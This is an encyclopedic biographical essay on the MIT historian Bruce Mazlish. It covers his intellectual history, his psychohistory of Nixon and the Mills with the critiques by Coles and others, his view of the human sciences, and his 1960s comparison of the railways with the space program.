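# Bruce Mazlish: historian of ideas, psychohistory, machines and globalization

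## Education, career at MIT and work on the history of ideas

Bruce Mazlish (September 15, 1923 – November 27, 2016) was an American historian who spent about half a century at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). He trained in the intellectual history of modern Europe, the study of how ideas arose, spread and changed there, based mainly on written works. Several of his books are conventional works in that field. He also wrote psychological biographies of political leaders, argued in *The Fourth Discontinuity* (1993) against a sharp break between people and machines, and helped found the study of globalization as a field of history. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences elected him a fellow in 1967, and he received the Toynbee Prize, an international award in social science, for 1986–87.

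Mazlish thought of these subjects as connected. In an interview with Yerxa (2004), *From Psychohistory to New Global History*, he recalled that the problems that interested him as a young historian extended beyond his discipline, region and period. He decided to risk crossing those boundaries rather than drop the problems. He said he kept coming back to the question of what it is to be a human being.

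### Education and early career

Mazlish was born in Brooklyn, attended Boys High School, which took students from all over New York, and entered Columbia University in 1940. MIT News' obituary, *Professor Emeritus Bruce Mazlish, pioneer in the field of global history, dies*, gives 1940, the year he turned seventeen, as the year he graduated from Columbia, almost certainly mistaking it for the year he entered. The army drafted him in 1943, and after infantry training he served in the East Asia Morale Operations branch of the Office of Strategic Services, the wartime forerunner of the CIA. After the war, Columbia gave him a bachelor's degree dated 1944.

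He told Yerxa that he came into history "almost by accident". He reported for *The Washington Daily News* for half a year, spent a year in Mexico on a novel, and then taught English and history at a preparatory school, staying one chapter ahead of his pupils in history. Colleges were growing fast as veterans returned, and he found a post in history at the University of Maine in Brunswick, where he taught for two years. His master's degree from Columbia (1947) was in literature, with a thesis on Daniel Defoe as a criminologist. He moved to modern European history for his doctorate. His teachers were Shepherd Clough and Jacques Barzun, according to the history blog Cliopatria (2009).

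Mazlish's doctoral thesis dealt with three conservative thinkers of the revolutionary era, Edmund Burke, Louis de Bonald and Joseph de Maistre. He later called the history of conservatism a foolish topic, far too large, and was pleased to have kept the thesis under 500 pages. While writing it he read Karl Mannheim, a founder of the sociology of knowledge, which relates what people think to their place in society. He included some of Mannheim's ideas, but Barzun wanted them removed and complained that the passage was badly written. Mazlish replied that the translation was his own, that the original was not much better, and that Mannheim had a great deal worth saying. "But he is a sociologist," Barzun answered. The interview gives only Mazlish's account, some fifty years later, and he may have embellished it. He said the exchange made him aware that disciplines can get in the way of inquiry,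 and much of his later work can be read as a response to Barzun's objection.

Most accounts date Mazlish's arrival at MIT to 1955, but according to the biographical note to his own essay, Mazlish (2000), *Biography becoming history*, he joined the faculty in 1950, left for two years and rejoined in 1955. In the essay, he asked why a liberal arts scholar would stay there "for almost 50 years". The earlier date is probably right, because its source is the closest to Mazlish himself and the absence fits the period in which he finished his doctorate, whose thesis dates from 1955. It also fits better with the MIT News obituary, which credits him with more than fifty years as an MIT professor, since he retired in 2003, only forty-eight years after 1955.

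Sources also differ on a smaller point, the date of his promotion to full professor. The author biography in Bookwire's *Conceptualizing Global History*, a bookseller's listing, gives 1960. The correct date is 1965, because in a press release from that year MIT (1965) named Mazlish among 32 faculty members who would become professors on July 1.

### A historian at an engineering school

Mazlish gave several reasons for going to MIT and staying. John Burchard, the dean of humanities and social science, drew him there with his belief in interdisciplinary work and in general education for engineers. Burchard's programme rested on the belief that MIT should produce "leaders" as well as technologists and scientists, and two MIT presidents, James Killian and later Jerome Wiesner, supported it. This appealed to Mazlish, a historian of modern Europe who described himself as "always straining at the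 geographical and chronological ties". He told Yerxa that at MIT one is "almost forced to be interdisciplinary".

Mazlish stayed at MIT because of his colleagues. He singled out Giorgio de Santillana, a historian of science, and Karl Deutsch, who began as a historian and moved to political science, partly under the influence of the mathematician Norbert Wiener. Wiener once asked Mazlish to read the manuscript of a novel he had brought to his office, and Mazlish found that he wanted only praise. Alfred Chandler, later the leading historian of business, was another colleague, and he and Mazlish were still working together in 2000. Jacob Bronowski, a British mathematician and writer, came as a visiting professor for a year and became Mazlish's co-author.

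History News Network's *Bruce Mazlish, Who Fused Psychoanalysis and History in His Books, Dies*, an extract from the *New York Times* obituary, reports that Mazlish traced his lifelong interest in the divide between science and the humanities to teaching European history to young scientists and engineers. He himself wrote only that the students were "always a challenge". Nearly all of them were men, and the humanities had no tenured women. His early timetable was heavy, with three courses and nine hours of teaching spread over six days a week. He told Yerxa that teaching a subject was the best way he knew to explore it, and his courses on the philosophy of history and "Marx, Darwin, and Freud" led him towards later books.

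After five years as chair of the history section, Mazlish headed the Department of Humanities from 1974 to 1979. The department had over 140 faculty in eleven sections, including philosophy, and was awkward to run. During these years MIT set up a Writing Program, and the history of science moved into a new program in Science, Technology and Society. When he stepped down, Mazlish recommended that each section become its own department, and MIT broke up the department along those lines a few years later. Though he had recommended the change, he recalled it "with mixed feelings" in his essay of 2000. He saw the break-up as part of a wider shift towards professionalism and pressure to publish, which he thought could bring "provincialism and narrowness of spirit" but also a sharper attention to research.

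Mazlish also helped found two journals. *History and Theory* began in 1960 with George Nadel as editor and an opening article by the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. The journal covered the philosophy of history, chiefly how historians explain things, and Mazlish helped edit it for its first ten years. In 1969 he helped secure money and an institutional home for *The journal of interdisciplinary history* (1970). MIT's own press published the first issue in autumn 1970, with Robert Rotberg and Theodore Rabb as editors, and Mazlish sat on the advisory board until he died. Historians at AHA's *Reflections on the Enterprise of Interdisciplinary History* (2020), a session for the journal's fiftieth year, described its purpose as linking history with the neighbouring social sciences and other humanities. Barzun had objected to just this kind of borrowing in the thesis.

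### Surveys of Western thought

Mazlish wrote his first book, *The Western Intellectual Tradition: From Leonardo to Hegel* (1960), with Bronowski. It traces modern science and modern social analysis to the same insights about the world, which people first reached during the Renaissance, and so covers political and scientific thinkers in a single history of some three centuries. The book has stayed in print. Mazlish said that he should not have attempted it so early in his career, but that its success established him as a "standard historian" and gave him some safety for the less standard work that followed. It also reached readers outside the profession. Kenneth Weisbrode, who later edited a journal with Mazlish, recalled in *Reflections on Bruce Mazlish* (2016) that a high school teacher had assigned it to him and that it was the first real book of history he read.

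Specialists were more critical. Martin Wight, a British scholar of international relations, called the book a "lively, competent, serviceable introduction" in his *Review of Jacob Bronowski and Bruce Mazlish, The Western Intellectual Tradition* (2023), which David Yost included in a collection of Wight's papers (Wight and Yost, *History and International Relations*). But Wight also found errors of fact. He noted that Socrates wrote no dialogues, that serfdom had all but vanished from western Europe by the eighteenth century, and that George III did not set out to impose absolute rule on England and America. Among the omissions he listed were the Jesuits, Grotius, Spinoza, Leibniz, Vico, Herder, the Counter-Reformation and the origins of the idea of progress.

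Wight's third complaint matters most because it concerns the book's thesis. He thought Bronowski and Mazlish credited thinkers for moving history towards views that people now favour. He preferred history that treats Pascal and Burke as sympathetically as Bayle and Rousseau, since it regards every generation as "equidistant from eternity". This problem is harder to correct than a wrong statement about serfdom, which a new edition can fix. If historians choose authors for their contributions to modern science and social thought, the finding that these authors lead up to both is partly a result of that choice. Leaving out Leibniz and the Jesuits makes the development of ideas from Leonardo onwards look more direct than it was.

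The second book, *The Riddle of History* (1966), filled some of the gaps, whether or not Mazlish had Wight in mind. It examines writers he called the "great speculators", who look past any one period and see in history the workings of a large system that holds for all times and peoples. Its chapters begin with Vico, who was missing from the earlier survey, and continue in order through Voltaire, Condorcet, Kant, Hegel, Comte, Marx, Spengler, Toynbee and Freud.

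In a newspaper review (Quigley, *Philosophers of History*), the historian Carroll Quigley wrote that books of this sort are often loose collections of essays, and he admired Mazlish for treating the ten thinkers as stages in one process of thought about the nature of society and how it changes. Quigley dated the process from about 1725 to about 1900, which doesn't fit well with the inclusion of Spengler and Toynbee, both twentieth-century authors. He rated the book, if anything, above H. Stuart Hughes's *Consciousness and Society*, a well-known study of the generation that followed. But he objected that Mazlish had not noticed that these thinkers, Marx especially, ignored the part that weapons and the control of weapons play in historical change. He also noted that Mazlish had not used recent cognitive research when touching on the idea that each age has its own way of seeing the world. The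 first omission reflects a limit of the genre, because a historian who follows an argument from one philosopher to the next can easily overlook what they overlooked.

### The origins of sociology

Mazlish spent much of the 1970s on psychological biography, then returned to the history of ideas with a more definite claim about where sociology came from. He began with the literature of the Industrial Revolution. The complaint that connections were breaking down ran "like a red line", he said, through all the humanists of the period. In their view, people had lost their ties to God, nature and one another, and the only tie left was the "cash nexus", in which money takes the place of personal relations. *A New Science* (Mazlish, 1989) follows this complaint through Burke, Adam Smith, Wordsworth, Thomas Carlyle and the novelists Dickens, Elizabeth Gaskell, Disraeli and George Eliot. In the interview,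 Mazlish added Hegel, Kant and the Brontës.

These writers proposed sympathy as the remedy. If the upper classes extended their sympathy downwards, the poor would see that their superiors felt their pain and were still connected to them. A novel about a mill town could thus help restore the ties that the mill had broken. Mazlish then turned to the classical sociologists, Ferdinand Tönnies, Georg Simmel, Émile Durkheim and Max Weber, and found the same complaint. Tönnies built his best-known book on it, contrasting *Gemeinschaft*, the close community of kin and custom, with *Gesellschaft*, a society of individuals bound by contract and interest. The sociologists, however, hoped that a science of society would relieve the condition of the poor where sympathy had failed. Mazlish placed George Eliot between the two groups.

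The book pleased sociologists more than historians. The publisher's page for the paperback, Mazlish (1993), *A New Science*, quotes one reader who found it the most interesting account of how people came to feel a need for sociology. A bookseller's listing, Mazlish (2004), *New Science Breakdown Of Conn*, quotes other reviewers by name. Harry Liebersohn, in the *American Historical Review*, thought Mazlish was the first to search "so boldly" for the ultimate intentions of the sociological tradition. Irving Louis Horowitz, in *History of European Ideas*, praised the extended discussions of Marx, Durkheim, Weber and the often neglected Tönnies. Publishers pick such lines to sell books, so they show that the work had serious admirers but reveal little about what its critics thought. Mazlish himself reported that his historian friends were not much interested and asked why he had not just written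 "good humanistic, intellectual history".

Gaskell, Carlyle and Eliot are excellent witnesses to what educated people in industrial Britain feared and how they expressed it. That so many of them, with different politics, made the same complaint is a real finding, but it does not establish that the ties had in fact broken. A weaver who moved to Manchester may have lost a squire and a parish and gained a chapel, a union and a street full of cousins. Finding out would require registers, wage books, membership rolls and letters from people who never published. The idea that the poor needed to learn how much their betters felt for them is itself the view of the better-off. Industry can also hardly be the whole cause of the worry, since Smith and Kant already shared it, and they died in 1790 and 1804, before factories had changed much of Europe.

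The step from the writers to the sociologists is even harder to prove. Most of the writers were English or Scottish, and the four sociologists were German and French. A theme found in both groups could have passed from one to the other, or each could have arrived at it separately in similar surroundings. To show that it was passed on, a historian has to find evidence that the sociologists read or cited the writers, or learned the theme from a teacher who connected them. The argument is persuasive about how sociology came to seem necessary to people who already thought in these terms, but it is incomplete as an account of what caused sociology, because universities, governments and statistical offices had their own reasons for wanting such a science.

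### Can the human sciences be scientific?

*The Uncertain Sciences* (1998) grew out of a survey of the social sciences that Mazlish had drafted about twenty years earlier and set aside because he felt he had not got it right. The book is about the human sciences, the disciplines that study people, such as sociology, economics, psychology and history. Mazlish asked what kind of knowledge they offer and whether it should be called science. The difficulty is that people in these disciplines are studying themselves, unlike physicists, who study things outside themselves.

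Positivism and hermeneutics have been the two broad approaches to understanding society. Positivism holds that knowledge of society should rest on observed evidence, as in the natural sciences. Hermeneutics interprets the meaning of texts and actions rather than explaining them by general laws. A positivist might look for the conditions under which riots break out, while a hermeneutic historian would ask what the rioters thought they were doing when they burned the tax office and left the bakery alone.

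Mazlish thought the opposition was false, and that history had produced it and could undo it. He was generous to the positivists. Francis Bacon was "a kind of hero" to him because Bacon challenged tradition, wanted many people to gather evidence over time, and did not promise certainty. Mazlish contrasted him with Descartes, who wanted certainty. Bacon and Auguste Comte, who gave positivism its name, had been more flexible than their later disciples. The historian Robert Bannister (2000), in *Review Of "The Uncertain Sciences" By B. Mazlish*, listed what Mazlish wished to keep from the tradition: results that others can check, a unified scientific method, and knowledge that accumulates.

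Mazlish thought those aims were not enough for the study of people, because human beings live by symbols and their cultures evolve, with unintended consequences that he called emergent. In his view, no single method can deal with such a species, so interpretation is also needed. Scholars can keep it from being private or arbitrary by presenting and debating their readings in public and testing them against observation. They can then arrive at what he called a "public reality", and he considered hermeneutics practised in this way scientific. He objected to postmodernists who, as he saw it, carried interpretation to the point of nihilism. As evidence that the human sciences had already achieved something, he cited the concepts of capital, free market and free labour, which help people understand capitalism, and those of class and ideology, which help them understand society. He thought the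 community that judges such knowledge should ideally be all of humanity, though it might take a few hundred or a few thousand years to form.

Bannister was sympathetic but unconvinced on several points. He doubted that calling all this "science" would remove the suspicion that the concepts of Marx or Comte, which people shaped at a particular moment and often used for their own ends, are less true than generalizations about gravity. Mazlish had claimed that even the novel gives scientific knowledge suited to its subject, and Bannister suggested that a different word might be needed. The argument is weak here because open debate can rule out careless readings, but two careful historians may still disagree about what the rioters meant, with no experiment to decide between them. Bannister also wondered whether all of humanity should share one scientific outlook, since the diversity of the species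 might suffer. He noticed remarks that came close to ranking peoples, such as the statement that the Nuer of Sudan are as human as modern people but "not as evolved" culturally. Such remarks fit poorly with a method that requires, first of all, understanding others on their own terms.

In the same year, the biologist E. O. Wilson made a rival proposal in *Consilience*, which argued for uniting the branches of knowledge. Mazlish understood Wilson to want sociobiology, the biological study of social behaviour, to be the basis for much of what we know about human beings. The two men met for a session at the American Academy of Arts and Sciences and, by Mazlish's account, "just talked past one another". Mazlish objected partly to Wilson's use of the word "consilience". William Whewell, the nineteenth-century philosopher who coined it, had meant one overriding idea that links many topics within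 a given field, as Darwin's natural selection does in biology, and not that one science should become the foundation for the others.

Mazlish's point about usage matters little, because Wilson's programme could succeed under another name even if Mazlish was right about Whewell. His substantial objection was that Wilson's work lacks hermeneutics, a criticism he also made of the scientist Jared Diamond. Biology may explain why human beings form groups and defend them, but it does not explain what Burke meant by tradition, and Mazlish counted understanding that as knowledge too. The human sciences themselves have not reconciled as he hoped. Bookforum's *Dropping Science*, an essay on their recent history, describes them as deeply fractured between rational-choice models, which explain behaviour by individual calculation, and historical and interpretive work.

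## Psychohistory and the study of political leaders

Much of Mazlish's work from the early 1960s to the end of the 1970s was in psychohistory, which uses psychology to explain the actions of people and groups in the past. He practised this human science long before he asked whether the human sciences could be scientific. He drew chiefly on psychoanalysis, Sigmund Freud's theory and therapy, which explain behaviour by unconscious motives and early experience. His psychohistorical books brought him wide public attention and some very harsh criticism.

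### How Mazlish came to the field

Mazlish first read Freud as one thinker among others. Teaching "Marx, Darwin, and Freud" at MIT made him curious whether historians could use Freud's ideas as well as describe them, and in the mid-1960s he started a course on the history of psychoanalysis. He told Yerxa that, to his knowledge, no historian had taught such a course before. The psychoanalyst Erik Erikson was teaching a similar one at Harvard, and the two were in contact. Erikson's *Young Man Luther* (1958), a study of the reformer's early life and inner conflicts, set the standard for other psychohistorians.

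Mazlish published the first edition of his anthology *Psychoanalysis and History* in 1963, before he taught the subject. In the interview, he dated the book to 1971, the year of the revised edition, and placed it after these events.

The American Academy of Arts and Sciences then paid for a study of whether psychohistory was feasible. Mazlish sat on the steering committee with Erikson, the sociologist Philip Rieff, the psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton and others. The Academy's page on Erikson's work with it, *Erik Homburger Erikson*, dates the project to 1966. Historians, psychologists, psychiatrists and social scientists met in a series of seminars. The Academy's *The Psychohistorical Process* records their agreement that such studies must work on several levels at once, from the individual mind to culture and politics, and must take account of social change. These requirements were sensible,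 but they left open whether anyone could meet them. Lifton edited the resulting book, *Explorations in Psychohistory* (1974). Its subtitle, *The Wellfleet Papers*, comes from the Cape Cod town where the group met. Mazlish was a founding member of the group.

Mazlish defended psychohistory by arguing that historians already rely on some psychology when they explain why people acted as they did, usually without spelling it out. Economic historians use economic theory, and he saw no reason why a historian of motives should not use the most insightful psychology available.

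Barzun, Mazlish's old doctoral teacher, disagreed. He spoke at a conference on psychohistory arranged by the historian Arthur Schlesinger Jr. Barzun thought Freud had added nothing to Pascal, the seventeenth-century French philosopher, and most of the historians there seemed to agree. Erikson said almost nothing in the formal session, but at lunch he whispered to a few colleagues, "Should I mention the word 'unconscious' to them?" Mazlish described the conference in a letter to The New York Review of Books in May 1973.

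Mazlish granted that earlier writers had glimpsed much of what Freud described. He argued that Freud had added a system of concepts, which he built on clinical evidence, worked through in detailed case histories and revised as he went. This answers Barzun's remark about Pascal, but it leaves a gap in the case for psychohistory, because even if historians should use the best psychology available, that may not be psychoanalysis. An economic historian can drop a theory of prices when the figures contradict it, but the philosopher Karl Popper had already made psychoanalysis a standard example of a theory that no observation could refute.

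### *In Search of Nixon*

Mazlish's best-known attempt to apply the method was *In Search of Nixon: A Psychohistorical Inquiry* (1972). Accounts differ on the book's timing relative to Watergate, the scandal that began when police caught burglars in the Democratic Party's offices on June 17, 1972. The book came out a month before the "revelations" according to MIT News, and a month before the break-in according to the Toynbee Prize Foundation's tribute to Mazlish. According to others, he was writing it during the Senate hearings of 1973.

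The last version is wrong. Kirkus Reviews' *The Nixons by Edwin P. Hoyt* (1972) covers a rival book due on June 2 and mentions that Mazlish's would appear "later this month". Kirkus reviews books before publication, so the month was probably May, which agrees with the Foundation. Mazlish therefore finished the book without knowing about Watergate. The confusion may come from the 1973 paperback, whose new introduction touches on the scandal.

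Mazlish had not treated Nixon and apparently never met him. He worked from speeches, public remarks, earlier biographies and *Six Crises*, Nixon's 1962 memoir. According to the blogger Pate (2013), in *In Search of Nixon 1*, Mazlish defended these sources by arguing that although other people wrote many of the speeches and had a hand in the memoir, Nixon advised, supervised, approved and wrote some of the material himself. The biographies contradicted one another even on whether Pat Nixon was older than her husband.

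Mazlish looked for themes that ran through Nixon's career and did not attempt a full biography. He thought these themes might solve what he called the "Nixon Problem", which was that even close observers found Nixon hard to understand. He ended with three traits: role identification, ambivalence and denial.

Mazlish connected Nixon's political behavior to the deaths of his brothers Arthur and Harold, both of whom died while Nixon was living at home. Harold had tuberculosis, and their mother took him to Arizona for the dry air, leaving Richard in California with his father. Mazlish thought these losses had left Nixon with guilt at having survived and a lasting fear of death. According to Time's *Behavior* column, Nixon might unconsciously seek out crises to confront that fear. Each crisis he survived would be a small victory over death, and he would soon need another.

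The first and last steps of this argument are fairly secure. The deaths are documented, and Nixon's own words show his taste for crisis. He wrote in *Six Crises* that people who have known great crisis "can never become adjusted to a more leisurely and orderly pace". After his re-election in 1972 he told an interviewer, "I believe in the battle". But Mazlish had to infer the steps in between, the fear and the guilt. If the main sign of a fear of death is that Nixon sought crises, the fear cannot also explain why he sought them. It needs independent evidence, such as a diary, a letter or the memory of someone he confided in, and Mazlish had little.

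A few months before the book appeared, the historian William A. Williams offered a different explanation in The New York Review of Books, arguing that Nixon was "fleeing forward". The phrase described a middle-class man who has found no settled place in society and turns every problem into a larger one because he would lose his identity if he stopped. As evidence, Williams cited Nixon's remark, made while practising law in New York, that he would die in four years if this was the end of the road. Mazlish could have cited the same remark as evidence of a fear of death, so it is not stronger evidence for either explanation, and Nixon may have meant only that he was restless and bored.

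The biographer Stephen Ambrose rejected the starting point, finding Nixon's childhood "so normal as to be dull", without traumas or betrayals. A 1987 review of Ambrose's book in The New York Review of Books offered a simpler explanation of the crises. Nixon had no close friends and no interests outside politics, so perhaps only a fight made him feel anything intensely. Nixon's own explanation was that people who have lived through great events find ordinary life flat afterwards. He also did not seek all six crises in his memoir, since one was Eisenhower's heart attack.

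Nixon's brother Donald, less than two years younger, also lived through the deaths of Arthur and Harold, and he went into business. As a psychoanalyst could point out, the same loss means different things to different children, so the loss alone does not predict the habit. Mazlish described the habit well. The deaths may have caused it, but his evidence could not make that explanation much more likely than the others.

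### Robert Coles and the argument over evidence

Reviewers disagreed sharply about the book. A Kirkus reviewer, quoted by the bookseller AbeBooks, called it the "most complete and dispassionate psychological sketch" of Nixon likely to appear for some time. The reviewer thought psychohistory was legitimate as long as it was "retrodictive", explaining past events rather than predicting future ones. This restriction keeps historians from making rash forecasts, but it also removes the easiest way to find out that an explanation is wrong.

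The fullest attack came from Robert Coles, a psychiatrist who admired Erikson and had written a book about him. In The New York Review of Books in March 1973, he objected that the traits Mazlish described did not distinguish Nixon from anyone else. Mazlish had written that ambivalence is in all of us, but that he had never dealt with a public figure as ambivalent as Nixon. Coles asked how anyone could measure that, and which other figures Mazlish had compared with Nixon. He also pointed to Mazlish's admission, two-thirds of the way through the book, that he had so far been discussing the "psychological banalities" of Nixon's character, and asked why, in that case, Mazlish had written it.

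Mazlish answered in his letter of May 1973 that private traits matter to history only when they combine with a leader's political and intellectual strengths. This deals well with the point about banalities, but he had no answer on measurement and instead asked how one would quantify the "measure of grace" that Coles hoped for in historians.

One of Coles's points comes close to a charge of circularity. Mazlish held that Nixon's three traits made him unusually difficult to analyse, and so treated the method's difficulty as a further fact about Nixon. Coles knew of many patients with the same traits who were not hard to know, and suggested that psychoanalysis might simply be the wrong tool. Mazlish's general reply was that conviction comes from "density of material", as a puzzle comes together from many pieces, and that summaries always sound like "parlor-room Freudian clichés". He also maintained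 that psychohistory can test psychoanalytic concepts against history. A dense pattern is some evidence, but if the historian used the theory to choose which details to collect, such as Nixon's food habits or his metaphors, their agreement with the theory is a weak test of it.

The third dispute was about diagnosis at a distance. Coles insisted that men like Nixon "are not 'patients' in treatment" and that even psychiatrists who see someone for years often cannot say why he got better. Mazlish replied that the historian wants to understand historical materials and has no patient to cure. This answers the charge of playing doctor, but it ignores the ways treatment can test an interpretation. A patient can reject it, report a dream that contradicts it or fail to improve, and Mazlish had no such tests for his interpretations of Nixon. In 1973 the American Psychiatric Association adopted a rule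 that its members should not give professional opinions on public figures they have not examined. The rule did not bind historians. The association also had a task force on psychohistory, and Mazlish was a consultant to it in 1974–75, according to the Institute for Advanced Study, where he had been a visiting member.

The exchange was bad-tempered, and Coles made the stronger case. Mazlish accused him of "sheer falsification of quotes" for writing that the book called Nixon "oral" and "anal", Freud's terms for character traits rooted in the earliest stages of childhood. Coles answered with page numbers, including a passage in which Mazlish wrote of his "feeling that Nixon had a strong quality of anality". Mazlish could fairly distinguish an element of character from a character type. Coles replied that he had never said the book made Nixon an "oral character type", though his article did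 speak of the President being "described or typed".

Coles's more damaging point was that Mazlish had written the foreword to Nancy Clinch's *The Kennedy Neurosis* (1973), which traced the Kennedys' failures in office to neurosis and treated their cigars as a Freudian symbol of potency. Mazlish had called the book "a landmark in political biography". He was more careful than Clinch in his own books, but he was the field's leading advocate, and his failure to tell her work from good work showed that the field had a problem with standards.

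### The Mills and the revolutionary ascetic

*James and John Stuart Mill: Father and Son in the Nineteenth Century* (1975) rests on much better evidence. James Mill, a philosopher and official of the East India Company, educated his son at home and started him on Greek at three. At twenty, John Stuart Mill fell into a long depression. He wrote in his *Autobiography* that it began to lift when he wept over a passage in a French writer's memoirs about losing his father. This account suits a psychoanalytic reading unusually well because Mill himself connected a father's death with his recovery. The published *Autobiography* hardly mentions his mother, but an early draft has a passage, which he cut, complaining that she lacked warmth.

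A historian can also compare the *Autobiography* with letters, and the father's published ideas with the son's. Mazlish wanted to join intellectual and psychological history in this way, and he told Yerxa that he thought his book on the Mills was a fine one. The sources still have limits, because Mill wrote about the crisis more than twenty-five years afterwards, when he already had a view of what had been wrong with his upbringing. But a reader who doubts the Freudian explanation can use the same pages to argue for another, such as overwork or the loss of faith in a creed, which was roughly Mill's own account. There was no comparable record of Nixon's feelings.

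In *Kissinger: The European Mind in American Policy* (1976), Mazlish returned to studying a living politician, then secretary of state. Henry Kissinger had published scholarly books on diplomacy before he held power, so Mazlish could examine his ideas as well as his personality. Mazlish and the journalist Edwin Diamond then studied a sitting president in *Jimmy Carter: A Character Portrait* (1979).

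In *The Revolutionary Ascetic* (1976) Mazlish moved from single lives to a political type. He took the concept of asceticism from Max Weber, who had argued that Protestant self-denial turned into disciplined work in the world. He drew on Freud for the idea that a leader need love nobody, while his followers love him. Mazlish's revolutionary ascetic has withdrawn his affections from particular people and attached them to an abstraction, such as the Revolution or the People. He denies himself comfort, which earns him trust, and he has few personal ties to hold him back. Mazlish's cases include Cromwell, Robespierre, Lenin and Mao. Robespierre, for example, signed the order for the arrest of Camille Desmoulins, a friend from his schooldays.

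The type is useful for asking why followers trust such men. It is less secure as an explanation of how revolutionaries succeed, because Mazlish chose his main cases from people who had already reached power. To test it, he would also have needed ascetics who failed and successful revolutionaries who were not ascetic. Coles had raised this problem in 1973 with the work of the political scientist E. Victor Wolfenstein, who traced the careers of Lenin, Trotsky and Gandhi to ambivalent relations with their fathers. Coles pointed out that thousands of people who led nothing had similar relations with theirs. Mao is a difficult case for another reason, since his doctor later described a private life that was far from ascetic. Mao's public image may have been enough for his followers, but then the explanation lies in what they believed about him rather than in where he had directed his affections.

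### Why the work did not accumulate

Mazlish never meant to spend his life on psychohistory, and he told Yerxa that most people in the field had not understood this. He said he had gone as far as he could with individuals. He found no satisfactory psychoanalytic theory of large events and movements, and came to think that historians and social scientists might be better placed than psychologists to supply one. His last attempt was a course called "The American Psyche", in which he used myths, legends, literature, rituals and monuments to describe a national character as a set of opposed tendencies. "That was about as far as I could get with psychohistory," he said. *The Leader, the Led, and the Psyche* (1990) collects work on both individuals and groups. Routledge's contents list runs from Darwin, Marx and Weber through Ayatollah Khomeini and "The 'Real' Richard Nixon" to a final part headed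 "Toward a Group Psychology".

He also attributed the field's troubles to a lack of "critical mass". People who knew about John Stuart Mill generally knew nothing about psychoanalysis, so they could not judge what counted as evidence or which inferences it allowed. Psychoanalysts were sympathetic but knew nothing about Mill. Studies of Gandhi and Luther had the same problem. As a result, nobody could build on earlier studies.

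This is a serious admission by the standard Mazlish later set in *The Uncertain Sciences*, where scholars make interpretation reliable by debating it in public. The admission may also put too much of the blame on readers. Economic historians won over colleagues who could not follow their statistics, partly because others could rework the figures and get a different answer. Psychohistorians had no equivalent procedure, and more readers with both kinds of training would not have provided one. The historian David Stannard went further in *Shrinking History* (1980). According to the reviewer Shalizi, Stannard thought psychohistorians had a bad theory and were in no position to apply it, and he devoted a chapter to their factual errors.

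Tomasz Pawelec, a Polish historian who has studied psychohistory from outside the field, offers another reason for its decline. In *Historian as a Social Psychotherapist*, Pawelec (2012) argues that many psychohistorians adopted therapists' aims along with their theory. They wanted to heal society, and this estranged them from academic historians. He finds this attitude strongest in the circle of Lloyd deMause, who called psychohistory "a science in a hurry" because humanity might soon destroy itself. Mazlish's letter answering Coles sets him apart from these psychohistorians, as a historian with no patient to cure. Yet in his foreword to Clinch, he had praised a writer who wished "to offer treatment to 'the American psyche'".

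In a longer study, *History and the Unconscious*, Pawelec (2020) judges that psychohistory's heyday has passed. He finds that relatively few people still practise it, and that its theories, methods and organizations have changed little since the turn of the millennium. But he thinks historians draw on its achievements far more often than the recent generation would admit. Borrowing that historians do not acknowledge is hard to count, and Pawelec is not neutral, having dedicated the English edition to Rudolph Binion, a psychohistorian to whom he owed a great deal.

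## Technology and the relation between humans and machines

Mazlish began writing about technology in the 1960s, while he was also working on Freud. He came to think that people should stop seeing a sharp break between themselves and their machines, and he argued for this by comparing the present with the past. His first such comparison was about rockets.

### Railways and the space program

In April 1962 NASA gave the American Academy of Arts and Sciences $181,000 to study how the space program would affect American society. Coopersmith (2008) traces the project's history in *Remembering the Space Age*. Raymond Bauer, a social psychologist at Harvard Business School, was its driving force. He wanted to anticipate "second-order" consequences, the effects of a technology beyond those intended. The committee in charge had no historians. Bauer asked Mazlish to develop the theme of historical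 analogies, and Mazlish edited *The Railroad and the Space Program* (1965). Coopersmith writes that Mazlish became involved because he was a fellow of the Academy, but the Academy had not yet elected him.

Mazlish told Yerxa that he suggested comparing space flight with the railways rather than with the more obvious age of exploration, though in Coopersmith's account the committee made the choice. The railways suited Bauer's question better because the Academy wanted to know what a huge technical system does to the society that builds it, whereas the voyages of Columbus are mostly a story about what travellers found. The railways were also old enough for historians to know how things had turned out. Mazlish treated both the railway and the space program as "a complex social invention" that needed engineers, large sums of money, new kinds of management and political allies. He noted that more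 than 120 British members of parliament sat on railway boards in 1872.

Mazlish's own chapter is about historical analogy in general, and Coopersmith considers it the book's greatest contribution. Mazlish warned that analogies give people emotional support, become myths and are then mistaken for models. He also saw that some events permanently change how people perceive the world. The railway had altered ideas of time and distance, so later advances could not seem as new. He thought an analogy had real value only if it allowed for such trends and compared whole systems rather than isolated features. It also needed detailed factual studies and as large a "fair sampling" as possible.

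Mazlish ended with five generalizations about social inventions. Their results are complex, so historians must study many factors together. There is usually another technical way to reach the same economic goal. Every such invention helps some areas and harms others, and its effects change as it develops. A national "style" shapes both how it emerges and what it does. These generalizations suggest good questions to ask about a new technology, but they are hardly predictions, since a governor of Mississippi could learn from them that NASA would do some harm somewhere, but not what harm or to whom.

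Robert Brandfon's chapter came closer to a usable comparison. The Illinois Central, a powerful railway monopoly, had entered Mississippi with aims quite different from those of the state's politicians and citizens. NASA was then setting up a test site there, and Brandfon asked whether the agency would improve local schools to hire local people, or bring in skilled workers from elsewhere.

Robert Fogel, a contributor to the book and an economic historian who later won a Nobel Prize, based his forecast on a difference between railways and rockets. He thought railways had mainly reduced the cost of things people were already doing, and that other transport could have done much of the work, whereas rockets had no substitute. He therefore expected the most important results of the space program to be knowledge from places that nobody could otherwise reach. Coopersmith calls this the book's most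 accurate prediction and its most ignored. It also likens the space program to exploration, the comparison Mazlish had set aside. Fogel was less successful when he relied on a current trend and assumed that supersonic airliners would soon leave rockets no advantage for travel on Earth. Very few such airliners ever flew.

Mazlish also suggested, in a comment on Leo Marx's chapter about railways and the American imagination, that a new perception of the Earth and space could be one of the space program's most significant effects. Coopersmith thinks the environmental movement has confirmed this prediction. Apollo's photographs of the whole Earth fit the claim well, but the movement also had earlier sources, such as Rachel Carson's book on pesticides, *Silent Spring* (1962).

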